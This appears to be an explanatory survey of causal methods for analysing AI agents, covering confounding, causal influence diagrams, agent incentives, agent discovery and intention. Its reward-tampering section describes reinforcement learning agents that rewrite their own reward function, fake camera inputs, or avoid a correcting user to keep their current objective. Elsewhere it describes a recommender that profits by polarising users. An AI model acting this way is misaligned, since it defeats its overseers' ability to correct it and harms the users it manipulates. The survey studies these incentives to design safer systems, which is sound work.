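# Causal methods for understanding and improving AI agents and their interactions

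## What is a causal question about an AI agent?

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies what happens when somebody changes something, and what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines it as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and adds that it needs assumptions that the study of correlations does not. Its usual subjects are medicines, schools and taxes. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions and would choose differently if their actions had different consequences. Both a program that plays a video game and a language model that browses the web and writes code can be agents in this sense.

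A causal question about an agent is about how its behaviour, or the result of its behaviour, depends on something that could have been different. For example, does the agent head for the reward, or for a landmark that is usually next to it? Would an agent that deleted a file still have deleted it if the instruction had been worded differently? Even very long records of what an agent has done are often not enough to answer such questions.

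### Three levels, on one agent

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). He says that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

The example is an invented coding agent that receives programming tasks and may look up the documentation before writing code. Three variables describe each run: Z is 1 if the task is hard, X is 1 if the agent looks up the documentation, and Y is 1 if the code works. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Here the arrows are Z → X (the agent mostly looks things up when the task is hard), Z → Y and X → Y.

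A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a random term. The random term stands for everything the model leaves out. For the coding agent:

- Half of the tasks are hard.
- The agent looks up the documentation on 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones.
- Each task comes with a luck number U from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the code works if U is no higher than a threshold. On easy tasks the threshold is 8 without a lookup and 9 with one. On hard tasks it is 2 without and 5 with.

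So a lookup helps on every kind of task. Now suppose an observer has a log of only X and Y. Nine in ten runs with a lookup are hard tasks, so their success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. Nine in ten runs without a lookup are easy tasks, so their success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. These rates are the conditional probabilities P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | X = 0), and they correctly describe the association between X and Y. But the observer might wrongly conclude from them that the documentation does harm.

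The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X in the model with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The agent now looks things up on every task, the arrow from Z to X is gone, and half of the tasks are still hard. The success rate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Forbidding lookups gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. Lookups therefore raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, even though in the log, tasks with lookups have a success rate 20 points lower than tasks without them.

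Task difficulty is what misleads the observer. It is a confounder: a common cause of X and Y, which makes them vary together for reasons other than the effect of X on Y. (Pearl keeps the word "confounding" for common causes that nobody has observed, since those do the damage.) If the log also records difficulty, the observer can correct for it with the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

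The formula weights hard and easy tasks by how common they are overall, whereas the plain conditional probability weights them by how common they are among runs with that value of X. The formula gives the right answer only if Z is the sole common cause of X and Y. Pearl points out that we cannot test this assumption from logs, however long, when the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, as this one does.

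A correlation can also make a harmful treatment look helpful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Physicians had prescribed it mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and those were the patients it helped.

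### Imagining one run differently

Counterfactual questions concern a particular case. For example, an agent did not look up the documentation in one run, and its code failed. Would the code have worked if the agent had looked it up? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions.

1. Abduction: use what happened to update the probabilities of the random terms. Hard tasks that fail without a lookup make up 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 of all runs, and easy ones 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. The task was therefore hard with probability 4/13 and easy with probability 9/13. If it was hard, U lies between 3 and 10; if it was easy, U is 9 or 10.
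2. Action: set X = 1, exactly as for an intervention.
3. Prediction: compute Y with the updated probabilities. On a hard task a lookup rescues the run if U is 3, 4 or 5, which is three cases in eight. On an easy task it rescues the run if U is 9, one case in two. The total is 4/13 × 3/8 + 9/13 × 1/2 = 6/13, or about 0.46.

That is well below the 0.70 for a fresh task, because the failure is evidence of bad luck, and the imagined run has the same luck.

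It carries over only because the model has a single luck number. Suppose instead that each task has two independent luck numbers, with U determining the outcome if the agent does not look and the other determining it if the agent does. Every log and every experiment would come out the same as before, but the counterfactual answer would be 4/13 × 0.5 + 9/13 × 0.9, or about 0.78.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is normal. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level cannot answer some questions at the higher levels (a model drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception). In one of their examples, two models both imply that a treatment has no average effect in any trial. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, one model implies that the patient would certainly have died without it, and the other implies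 that the patient would certainly have survived.

Results like these give some support to the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 for doing causal inference without counterfactuals. His objection seems weaker for software than for patients. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) run the agent and its environment as programs whose randomness all comes from a recorded seed. Unlike a doctor with a patient, an analyst can reset such a system to an earlier state, change one thing and observe what follows.

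This requires a faithful simulator and access to the agent. An analyst may have neither, and must then rely on prior knowledge about similar agents. In one test, the researchers saw an unknown agent collect a red pill in a room with one of two gates open. They compared it with two agents they had trained themselves, one to prefer red pills and one to prefer green, and estimated a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would also have taken the red pill behind the other gate. This estimate assumes that the unknown agent is one of those two types, and the researchers acknowledge that such counterfactuals cannot be checked against experience.

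### An agent that passes the test for the wrong reason

Déletang and colleagues work through six small cases, all in grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. The case that bears most directly on confounding uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the standard mazes one floor type always goes with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. The analyst does not see the procedure that sets up the maze, which is the common cause of the floor type and the pill's position.

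The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agent A trained only on the two standard mazes, while Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents collect the pill nearly every time in the standard mazes, so watching them there gives no reason to prefer either.

The researchers then broke the link between the pill's location and the floor. Starting from a standard maze, they randomly chose whether to move the pill to the other arm, left the floor unchanged, and let the agent finish. In a separate manipulation, they changed the floor at random. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

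| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only, pill on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Analyst sets the pill to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analyst sets the floor that usually goes with a left-hand pill | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A follows the floor. When the floor no longer indicates where the pill is, the agent finds the pill about as often as it would by chance. Agent B follows the pill and ignores the floor. The gap between 0.996 and 0.536 is far too wide to be due to sampling error, although the researchers report no confidence intervals.

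An observer of the maze could not have used the adjustment formula, even with the floor type recorded for every run. The formula requires the probability of going left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the "wrong" one. That combination never occurs in the standard mazes, so someone has to create the missing cases. With the coding agent, every combination occurs occasionally, so a long enough log would be sufficient.

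Moving the pill shows that something else is guiding agent A but not what it is, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They suspected the floor because a person looking at the maze can see that it varies. In a richer environment there could be very many possible causes, and the researchers say that finding good hypotheses is laborious and that they don't know how to automate it. The agents are also tiny by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that passing a test can mislead than of how often it does.

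### Where to intervene

Hammond and colleagues use the term "hard intervention" for fixing a variable at a value. A soft intervention replaces the rule that produces the variable with another, which may still respond to circumstances. Either kind can be applied to an AI agent in at least five places.

- In the environment, the analyst changes the agent's surroundings or its position in them: when Déletang and colleagues pushed a memoryless agent to the opposite wall of a corridor, its success rate fell from about 98% to 11% or less, which revealed that it had been using the wall to remember which way to turn.
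- In the input or history, the analyst edits what the agent has observed or done so far, for instance by rewording a message, and lets it continue from there.
- In the internal activations, the analyst overwrites numbers that the agent's neural network computes on the way to an action.
- In the training objective, the developer changes what training rewards, and so changes the rule behind all of the agent's later actions.
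- In other agents, the analyst fixes what one agent does and watches the rest: of two agents that usually stepped the same way, the researchers forced one to the left, and when the other went right, the probability that this other agent was the leader rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

Other agents may react to the change, and describing their reactions requires a few terms from game theory. A decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision, given what the agent observes there. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules. Its utility is a number that the modeller assumes the agent tries to maximise on average, since outcomes are uncertain. This average is called expected utility. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility given the other agents' policies. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no agent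 can gain by changing only its own policy.

For example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other. It is a Nash equilibrium if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If an engineer reprograms one robot to keep right, the result depends on whether the other robot learns of the change in time to adjust its policy. Ordinary causal graphs have no standard way to express that difference.

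### How causal graphs came to include agents

Influence diagrams, which represent a decision-maker in a graph, are older than the tools for doing causal inference with graphs. Howard and Matheson described them in 1984 as an aid to people facing complicated decisions. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) explain the idea with a garden sprinkler. An ordinary graph of rain, sprinkler and green grass specifies the probability that the sprinkler runs in each kind of weather. The graph becomes an influence diagram if an agent chooses that probability instead and a utility is added for the agent to pursue.

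In the 1990s, Heckerman and Shachter proposed joining these diagrams to causal models. Dawid, in a 2002 paper on influence diagrams for causal modelling, represented interventions by adding a node with no probability distribution. The node's setting shows whether a variable takes its natural course or someone has fixed it from outside. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) surveys the many meanings people have given such graphs and still judges the version with explicit intervention nodes the cleanest.

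In 2003, Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. They wanted to make equilibria easier to compute, and the graph helps by showing which decisions are relevant to which others. As Hammond and colleagues note, the arrows between ordinary variables in these diagrams need not represent causes, so the diagrams cannot in general be used to answer questions about interventions in the environment.

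Causal work on AI agents dates from about 2019, when Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg studied what an agent has reason to do using causal influence diagrams, in which the arrows represent causes. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues added interventions and counterfactuals to Koller and Milch's multi-agent setting and called the result causal games.

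## How can a diagram show what an agent has reason to do?

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node: decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for its utility, and ordinary nodes for all other variables. No arrows leave utility nodes. An arrow into an ordinary or utility node represents causation, but an arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that when the agent chooses, it knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from.

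*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses these diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained towards some objective. The diagrams are appealing partly because they require much less knowledge than a full model. Someone who knows which variables affect which, but not how strongly, can still work out which incentives are possible.

To calculate quantities from the diagram, the modeller adds an equation and a random term for every node except the decision. The agent then chooses a policy, which specifies how the decision is made. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as usual.

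### A recommender with two posts

The following example is invented, though it simplifies a case that Everitt and colleagues discuss. A recommender sends each user either a neutral or a polarising post (the decision D). All users start out with mild opinions. The user's opinion O then turns extreme with probability 0.1 after a neutral post and 0.6 after a polarising one. The utility U is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U, and the click probabilities are:

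| | Mild opinion | Extreme opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Polarising post | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A neutral post gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52 expected clicks. A polarising post gets 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70, so the optimal policy is to send polarising posts.

The polarising post could get more clicks because it changes the user's opinion, or simply because it is more clickable. To separate the two, we can suppose that the user sees the polarising post but ends up with the opinion that a neutral post would have produced. Expected clicks are then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, lower than the 0.52 for a neutral post. So the whole advantage of the polarising post comes from its effect on opinions.

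The imagined quantity is a nested counterfactual, written U_{O_d}: the decision affects opinion as if it had been d, and affects everything else as it really was. Everitt and colleagues use it to define an instrumental control incentive. The agent has such an incentive on a variable X, in a situation where it has observed pa, if for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d such that

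E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

In the example, the two sides are 0.45 and 0.70. The corresponding sign in the graph is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, which here is D → O → U.

An instrumental control incentive on opinion shows that the decision affects utility through opinion, but not which way the agent will push opinion. Suppose extreme users clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. A polarising post would then get 0.46 expected clicks and a neutral post 0.52, so the optimal recommender would send neutral posts. But a neutral post combined with the opinion that a polarising post would have produced would get 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. Because this differs from 0.52, the definition still gives an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the optimal agent chooses the post that polarises less.

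### Three related concepts

The instrumental control incentive grew out of an older concept, the value of control, which is how much the agent would gain if it could set X by any rule it liked. If the recommender could make every user extreme, it would get 0.90 clicks instead of 0.70, so control of opinion is worth 0.20. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), by Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg, used this concept under the name "intervention incentive". As Carey, Langlois and colleagues explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), the difficulty is that the older concept covers things the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but that tells us little about which moves it will play. The instrumental control incentive therefore counts only the influence that the agent's decision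 actually has.

The value of information is the gain from observing X before deciding. Suppose that 60% of the recommender's users are impressionable, so a polarising post always makes them extreme but never has that effect on the other 40%. The averages above stay the same. A recommender that cannot tell the groups apart still gets 0.70 clicks per post. If it can tell them apart, it sends polarising posts to the first group (0.90) and neutral posts to the second (0.52), for an average of 0.748. The value of knowing a user's group is therefore 0.048 clicks per post.

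A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that setting the variable differently would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The agent does not need to observe the variable itself. For example, it might see only a browsing history that depends on how impressionable the user is.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between these last two concepts with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade. The model's inputs are the applicant's school and gender, and gender has no effect on grades.

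Race has a response incentive here, because an accurate model uses the school and so responds to race indirectly. It has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the model knows the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs, race gains value of information but loses its response incentive, because the model has no input through which to respond to it. The researchers prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that a different value of the attribute would have changed some decisions.

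### Reading incentives off the graph

Three of the four graphical criteria depend on working out which observations could be useful. An observation X is "nonrequisite", and its information link is irrelevant, if

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here Pa^D is the set of variables the agent observes, and U^D is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision. The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, which means that every path between X and those utilities is blocked, given the decision and the other observations. A path may follow arrows in either direction. If it passes through a node W as a chain (→ W →) or a fork (← W →), knowing W blocks it. If two arrows on the path meet at W (→ W ←), the path is blocked unless we know W or something downstream of W.

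In the grade example, gender is nonrequisite because its only arrow goes into the prediction, and knowing the prediction and the school blocks every path from gender to accuracy. The school is requisite because the path from school through education and grade to accuracy is open. Deleting all the nonrequisite links gives the "minimal reduction" of the graph.

| Concept | What it asks about a variable X | When the graph allows it |
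|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent gain by observing X first? | X is not downstream of D, and a link X → D would be requisite |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to X? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain if it could set X? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to U |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility through X? | The graph has a directed path from D through X to U |

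Everitt and colleagues prove that each criterion is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness means that if the graph fails the criterion, the incentive is absent whatever the equations and probabilities are. Completeness means that if the graph meets the criterion, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, so a stricter criterion that uses only the graph would miss the incentive in some models.

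Completeness proofs work by building such a model. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the simplest case, in which X is a fair coin and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent always scores 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

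In practice, a missing path is therefore much more informative than a path, because it rules something out, whereas a path only shows that the numbers need checking.

A designer can also use the criteria to change a system. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues propose replacing actual clicks in the objective with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path D → O → U. In the invented example, a user with mild opinions would click with probability 0.5 on a neutral post and 0.4 on a polarising one, so the recommender now sends neutral posts. Actual clicks fall from 0.70 to 0.52, and a company may object to that loss.

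The fix also depends on how engineers train the prediction model. If they use ordinary logs, in which opinions had already shifted before the click, the model will predict 0.52 and 0.70 and the recommender will go back to recommending polarising posts. The diagram would still have no path through the user's actual opinion, so the polarisation would now be a side effect, which the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes by design.

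### Reward tampering

The most detailed application of these diagrams is to reinforcement learning agents that might interfere with their own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with that function's input.

In the standard picture, an action A1 changes the state of the world S2, and the state determines the reward R2. But the reward function is usually a program on a computer, and the agent's actions may be able to change it. If we add the reward function at time 2 to the diagram as Θ2, there is a second path from action to reward, A1 → Θ2 → R2. Changing the reward function may then be an instrumental goal, meaning a way to get reward.

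The running example is a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two floor tiles set the reward per rock and per diamond, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. The user wants only diamonds. The reward function initially rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. An optimal standard agent sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything.

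One remedy, which the researchers trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to score its imagined futures with the reward function it has now. Later changes to the function then cannot raise the score directly. What happens next depends on how the agent plans:

- If the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow the later reward function, the path A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3 remains. The agent has a reason to preserve its present function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.
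- If the agent plans as though it will keep pursuing its present function, that path is gone. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

The second result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state. The claim that the first kind of agent has no reason to do anything to its function but preserve it also requires that the function carry no information about how the world will develop. These assumptions appear in the diagrams as missing arrows, and they can fail. For example, if other parties can inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

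Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. If the feedback is informative only about that, and affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. We usually want this, but the agent could still interrogate the user forcefully. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct update.

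The input version of the problem is like an agent taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. To address it, the researchers discuss computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. An agent that has taped over its camera can still correctly believe that the diamonds haven't moved. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately and the observations sometimes reveal real progress on the task.

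Everitt and colleagues conclude that each kind of tampering has at least one design under which it is not an instrumental goal. Their analysis seems to me clearer than informal proposals, several of which had unstated assumptions. But the evidence consists of arguments about idealised agents and very small worlds. The designs do not help with choosing a good reward function, and the paper leaves building and testing scalable versions as a next step.

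### Comparing designs for safe systems

Drawing several proposals in the same notation makes it easier to see where they differ. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws about ten of them, including two ways for an agent to learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the agent's reward comes from a model trained on human feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the agent both try to satisfy the person's true preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the agent infers them from what the person does.

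Although the two sound alike, the reward depends on the preferences directly in the second and only through the feedback in the first. The feedback in turn depends on what the agent has done so far, so there is a path from the agent's actions through the feedback to its later rewards. Anyone choosing reward modelling has to consider that path.

The diagrams also explain a problem with systems that make predictions. Suppose a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction may itself bankrupt the company, and the system is then rewarded for being accurate. In the diagram, a path runs from the prediction through the real world to the reward. A "counterfactual oracle" avoids this problem because its reward depends on how accurate the prediction would be in a hypothetical world where nobody reads it. This removes the link from the real world to the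 reward, although the prediction can still affect the real world.

### When the diagram is wrong or the agent is not optimal

This analysis depends on the arrows being right, and data on the agent's behaviour may not be enough to check them. Suppose, in a variant of the recommender, that polarising posts always make users extreme and neutral posts never do. Then, under any policy, the logs look the same whether users click because of the post or because of their opinion, but only the diagram in which opinion affects clicks has the path D → O → U. To tell the two diagrams apart, someone would have to change opinions independently of the posts. Everitt and colleagues make the same point in *Agent Incentives* with pairs of diagrams that agree on every joint distribution but differ in their incentives.

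A diagram can also be correct but too coarse. If a single node stands for the whole state of the world, including the computer that holds the reward function, the diagram doesn't show the path by which the agent could tamper with that function. So the analyst must already suspect tampering to draw a diagram detailed enough to show it.

Defenders reply that the arrows in this field are often easier to know than those in medicine, because many of them follow from engineers' design choices about what the system observes and how to compute its reward. I find this fairly convincing for the arrows inside the system but much less so for those that pass through people, such as the effect of posts on opinions, and the arrows that pass through people are often the ones that matter.

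The other objection is that both incentives are defined in terms of optimal policies, and trained networks are not optimal. Even for an optimal agent, incentives can fail to show which variable it will follow. In the T-shaped mazes of Déletang and colleagues, agent A could do equally well during training by following the floor or the pill. Neither variable has a response incentive, because an optimal policy could ignore either one, so no analysis of incentives could have predicted which the agent would follow. A network might also have learned a goal that differs from its training reward, a possibility that the reward-tampering paper explicitly sets aside.

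Carey and colleagues (2020) claim only that the analysis predicts behaviour "imperfectly", assuming an agent smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt and colleagues, in their comparison of safety designs, go a little further. They argue that a utility need not physically exist inside the system, as long as treating the system as an agent that maximises it gives good predictions. They think this is already true of present systems and will be increasingly true of more capable ones, though they accept that the approach is of little help with limited reasoning or with inputs designed to fool an imperfect system.

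Some incentives take more capability to act on than others. The recommender doesn't need a concept of opinion to act on its incentive. If it tries both posts often enough and counts clicks, it will find that one leads to more clicks than the other (0.70 versus 0.52). An agent would need far more capability to rewrite a reward function on another computer.

The proof that a missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive holds for any policy, not just an optimal one. If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, no agent can gain by influencing X, however capable it is. An agent might still influence X by accident, or because it has learned some other goal. The corresponding result for response incentives is weaker. It shows only that some optimal policy ignores the variable, so a trained grade predictor could still respond to gender.

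In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of the graph. It doesn't show which incentives are stronger, which is a serious gap when a design trades one incentive against another, and it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### More than one decision

Most agents act many times. Treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision works for some purposes, but it hides what the agent knows at each step. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the value-of-information criterion to several decisions. They use a procedure that Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000, which deletes nonrequisite links one at a time because each deletion can make another link nonrequisite. The order of deletion does not affect the final graph. If a link from an ordinary variable survives, the variable has positive value of information in at least one model with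 that graph.

The proof covers "soluble" diagrams, where the agent can always choose its best rule for one decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and actions satisfies this, and so do some forgetful agents. The criterion can fail for links from past decisions. Suppose an agent decides D, then D′, and both affect U. The link D → D′ remains after the procedure, but it is worthless because the agent can fix its choice for D in advance and then has nothing to remember. The result concerns only one of the four concepts. Hammond and colleagues hope that causal games will provide the basis for work on incentives among several agents.

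*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) approaches repeated decisions from economics. Its models can limit which actions are available and can leave some starting variables open, with no equation or distribution. An analyst can use the open variables to join two models, or to join a model to itself so that one period's results become the next period's starting point.

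Splitting a problem this way can save a lot of computation. Suppose each half has 1,000 possible policies and the variables connecting the halves can take 10 combinations of values. Searching every pair of policies means checking 1,000,000 pairs. Solving the second half once for each combination and then solving the first half means checking 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 policies. Splitting is valid if the second half's decisions and observations block every path from the connecting variables to its utilities.

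These models explicitly include memory. In one example, a consumer with an uncertain income chooses how much to spend, how to update an estimate of that income, and how accurately to remember the estimate. Remembering it more accurately reduces the consumer's utility. Benthall and Lujan argue that their framework is strictly more expressive than partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its situation. Their claim relies on the usual analysis of those processes, which assumes that the agent forms the best beliefs its observations allow.

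This partly answers the complaint about perfect agents, because the diagram now includes forgetting and the cost of remembering. But solving the model still means finding the best decision rules within those limits. The paper covers only a single agent, leaves algorithms for fitting the models to data to future work, and does not extend the four incentive criteria to these models.

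## Which experiments show that a system is an agent, and what it aims at?

Drawing a causal influence diagram requires knowing which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility, and neither is obvious in a trained system. A rock that blocks a pipe may produce a result somebody wanted, but we would not call it an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different consequences. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

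### Changing the consequences

To run this test, an experimenter has to change how a variable depends on its causes, not only the variable's value. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every ordinary variable V with a mechanism variable Ṽ, which stands for the rule or distribution that produces V. A mechanised graph contains both kinds of variable.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 its final position (X) is on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the utility U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The mechanism variables are D̃, which is the mouse's decision rule, X̃, which is p, and Ũ, which is q. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

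| | Cheese if the mouse goes right | Cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The experimenter keeps each change in place for many rounds so the mouse can learn about it, then records which way the mouse goes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the arrows. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. The mouse switches from right to left when the cheese moves, which gives the arrow Ũ → D̃, and also when the ice changes, which gives X̃ → D̃.
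2. Separate ends from means. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. U has no effects to cut off, so the response to the cheese's location remains.
3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. Make its position independent of its choice, and it stops responding to the cheese's location as well.
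4. Label the variables. The arrow Ũ → D̃ has passed both checks, which makes it "terminal". A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, so U is a utility and D is a decision. X is neither. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The first three steps make up the paper's first algorithm, and the fourth step is the second algorithm. A third algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts with a proposed diagram and derives the mechanism arrows that an experimenter should find if the diagram is right.

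Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram under five assumptions:

- Paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to one agent, and no such path connects two agents.
- Every agent responds optimally to every change in a mechanism.
- An agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of what they bring about.
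- The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The first assumption fails when a person and a robot share a utility, and the procedure then counts them as one agent. The second and fifth assumptions are the hardest to satisfy outside a simulator. Step 1 can also require a great many tests. Ten two-valued variables form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair must be tested under up to 256 settings of the other eight variables, although faster methods exist for some graphs. Kenton and colleagues work through their examples by reasoning about optimal policies, so the examples are better evidence that the procedure is coherent than that it is practical.

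Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning are not agents on their own, because they are frozen after training, but they are agents when considered together with the training process, which adapts. Language models are a less clear case, because they can adapt to a change that the prompt describes.

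Mechanised graphs also show why reading incentives off an ordinary diagram can go wrong. If a recommender maximises predicted clicks, its policy still depends on how users react to posts, because engineers fit the predictions to past logs. Only the mechanised graph has arrows for this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

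### Intended outcomes and side effects

Even if we know that a system adapts to the consequences of its actions, we still need to find out which consequences it intended. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, but not to destroy the car. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test whether an agent intended an outcome by asking whether guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action at least as good for the agent. If it would, the agent intended the outcome.

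Suppose the insurance money is worth 30 to Bob and the garage is worth 10. Burning the garage gives him 30 − 10 = 20, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he got the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 30, so he would not burn it. This means he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, so he would still burn it. This means he did not intend to destroy the car.

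In symbols, an agent with policy π intends the values of a set of variables Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

and no smaller set would do. The subscript Y_π means that Y takes the values it would have had under π. A set is necessary because an agent may need several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to get a tax deduction, but prefer to keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The requirement that the set be minimal keeps out the charity's newsletter, which also arrives. The full definition can also limit the guarantee to particular values of the random terms, so that an agent does not intend a lucky result that would have happened anyway.

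Ward and colleagues prove that an outcome can be intended only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility. An instrumental control incentive has the same condition. Their definition of intention is narrower than some legal ones, which can treat a nearly certain side effect as indirectly intended. For example, the law can treat the passengers' deaths this way when someone bombs a plane for the insurance, even if the bomber doesn't want them to die.

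The definition refers to the agent's own beliefs, which are hard to inspect in an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is made certain. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain.

They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When earlier researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. In another demonstration, GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. The apple is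 a useful control because a language model may change its reply for many reasons when the prompt changes.

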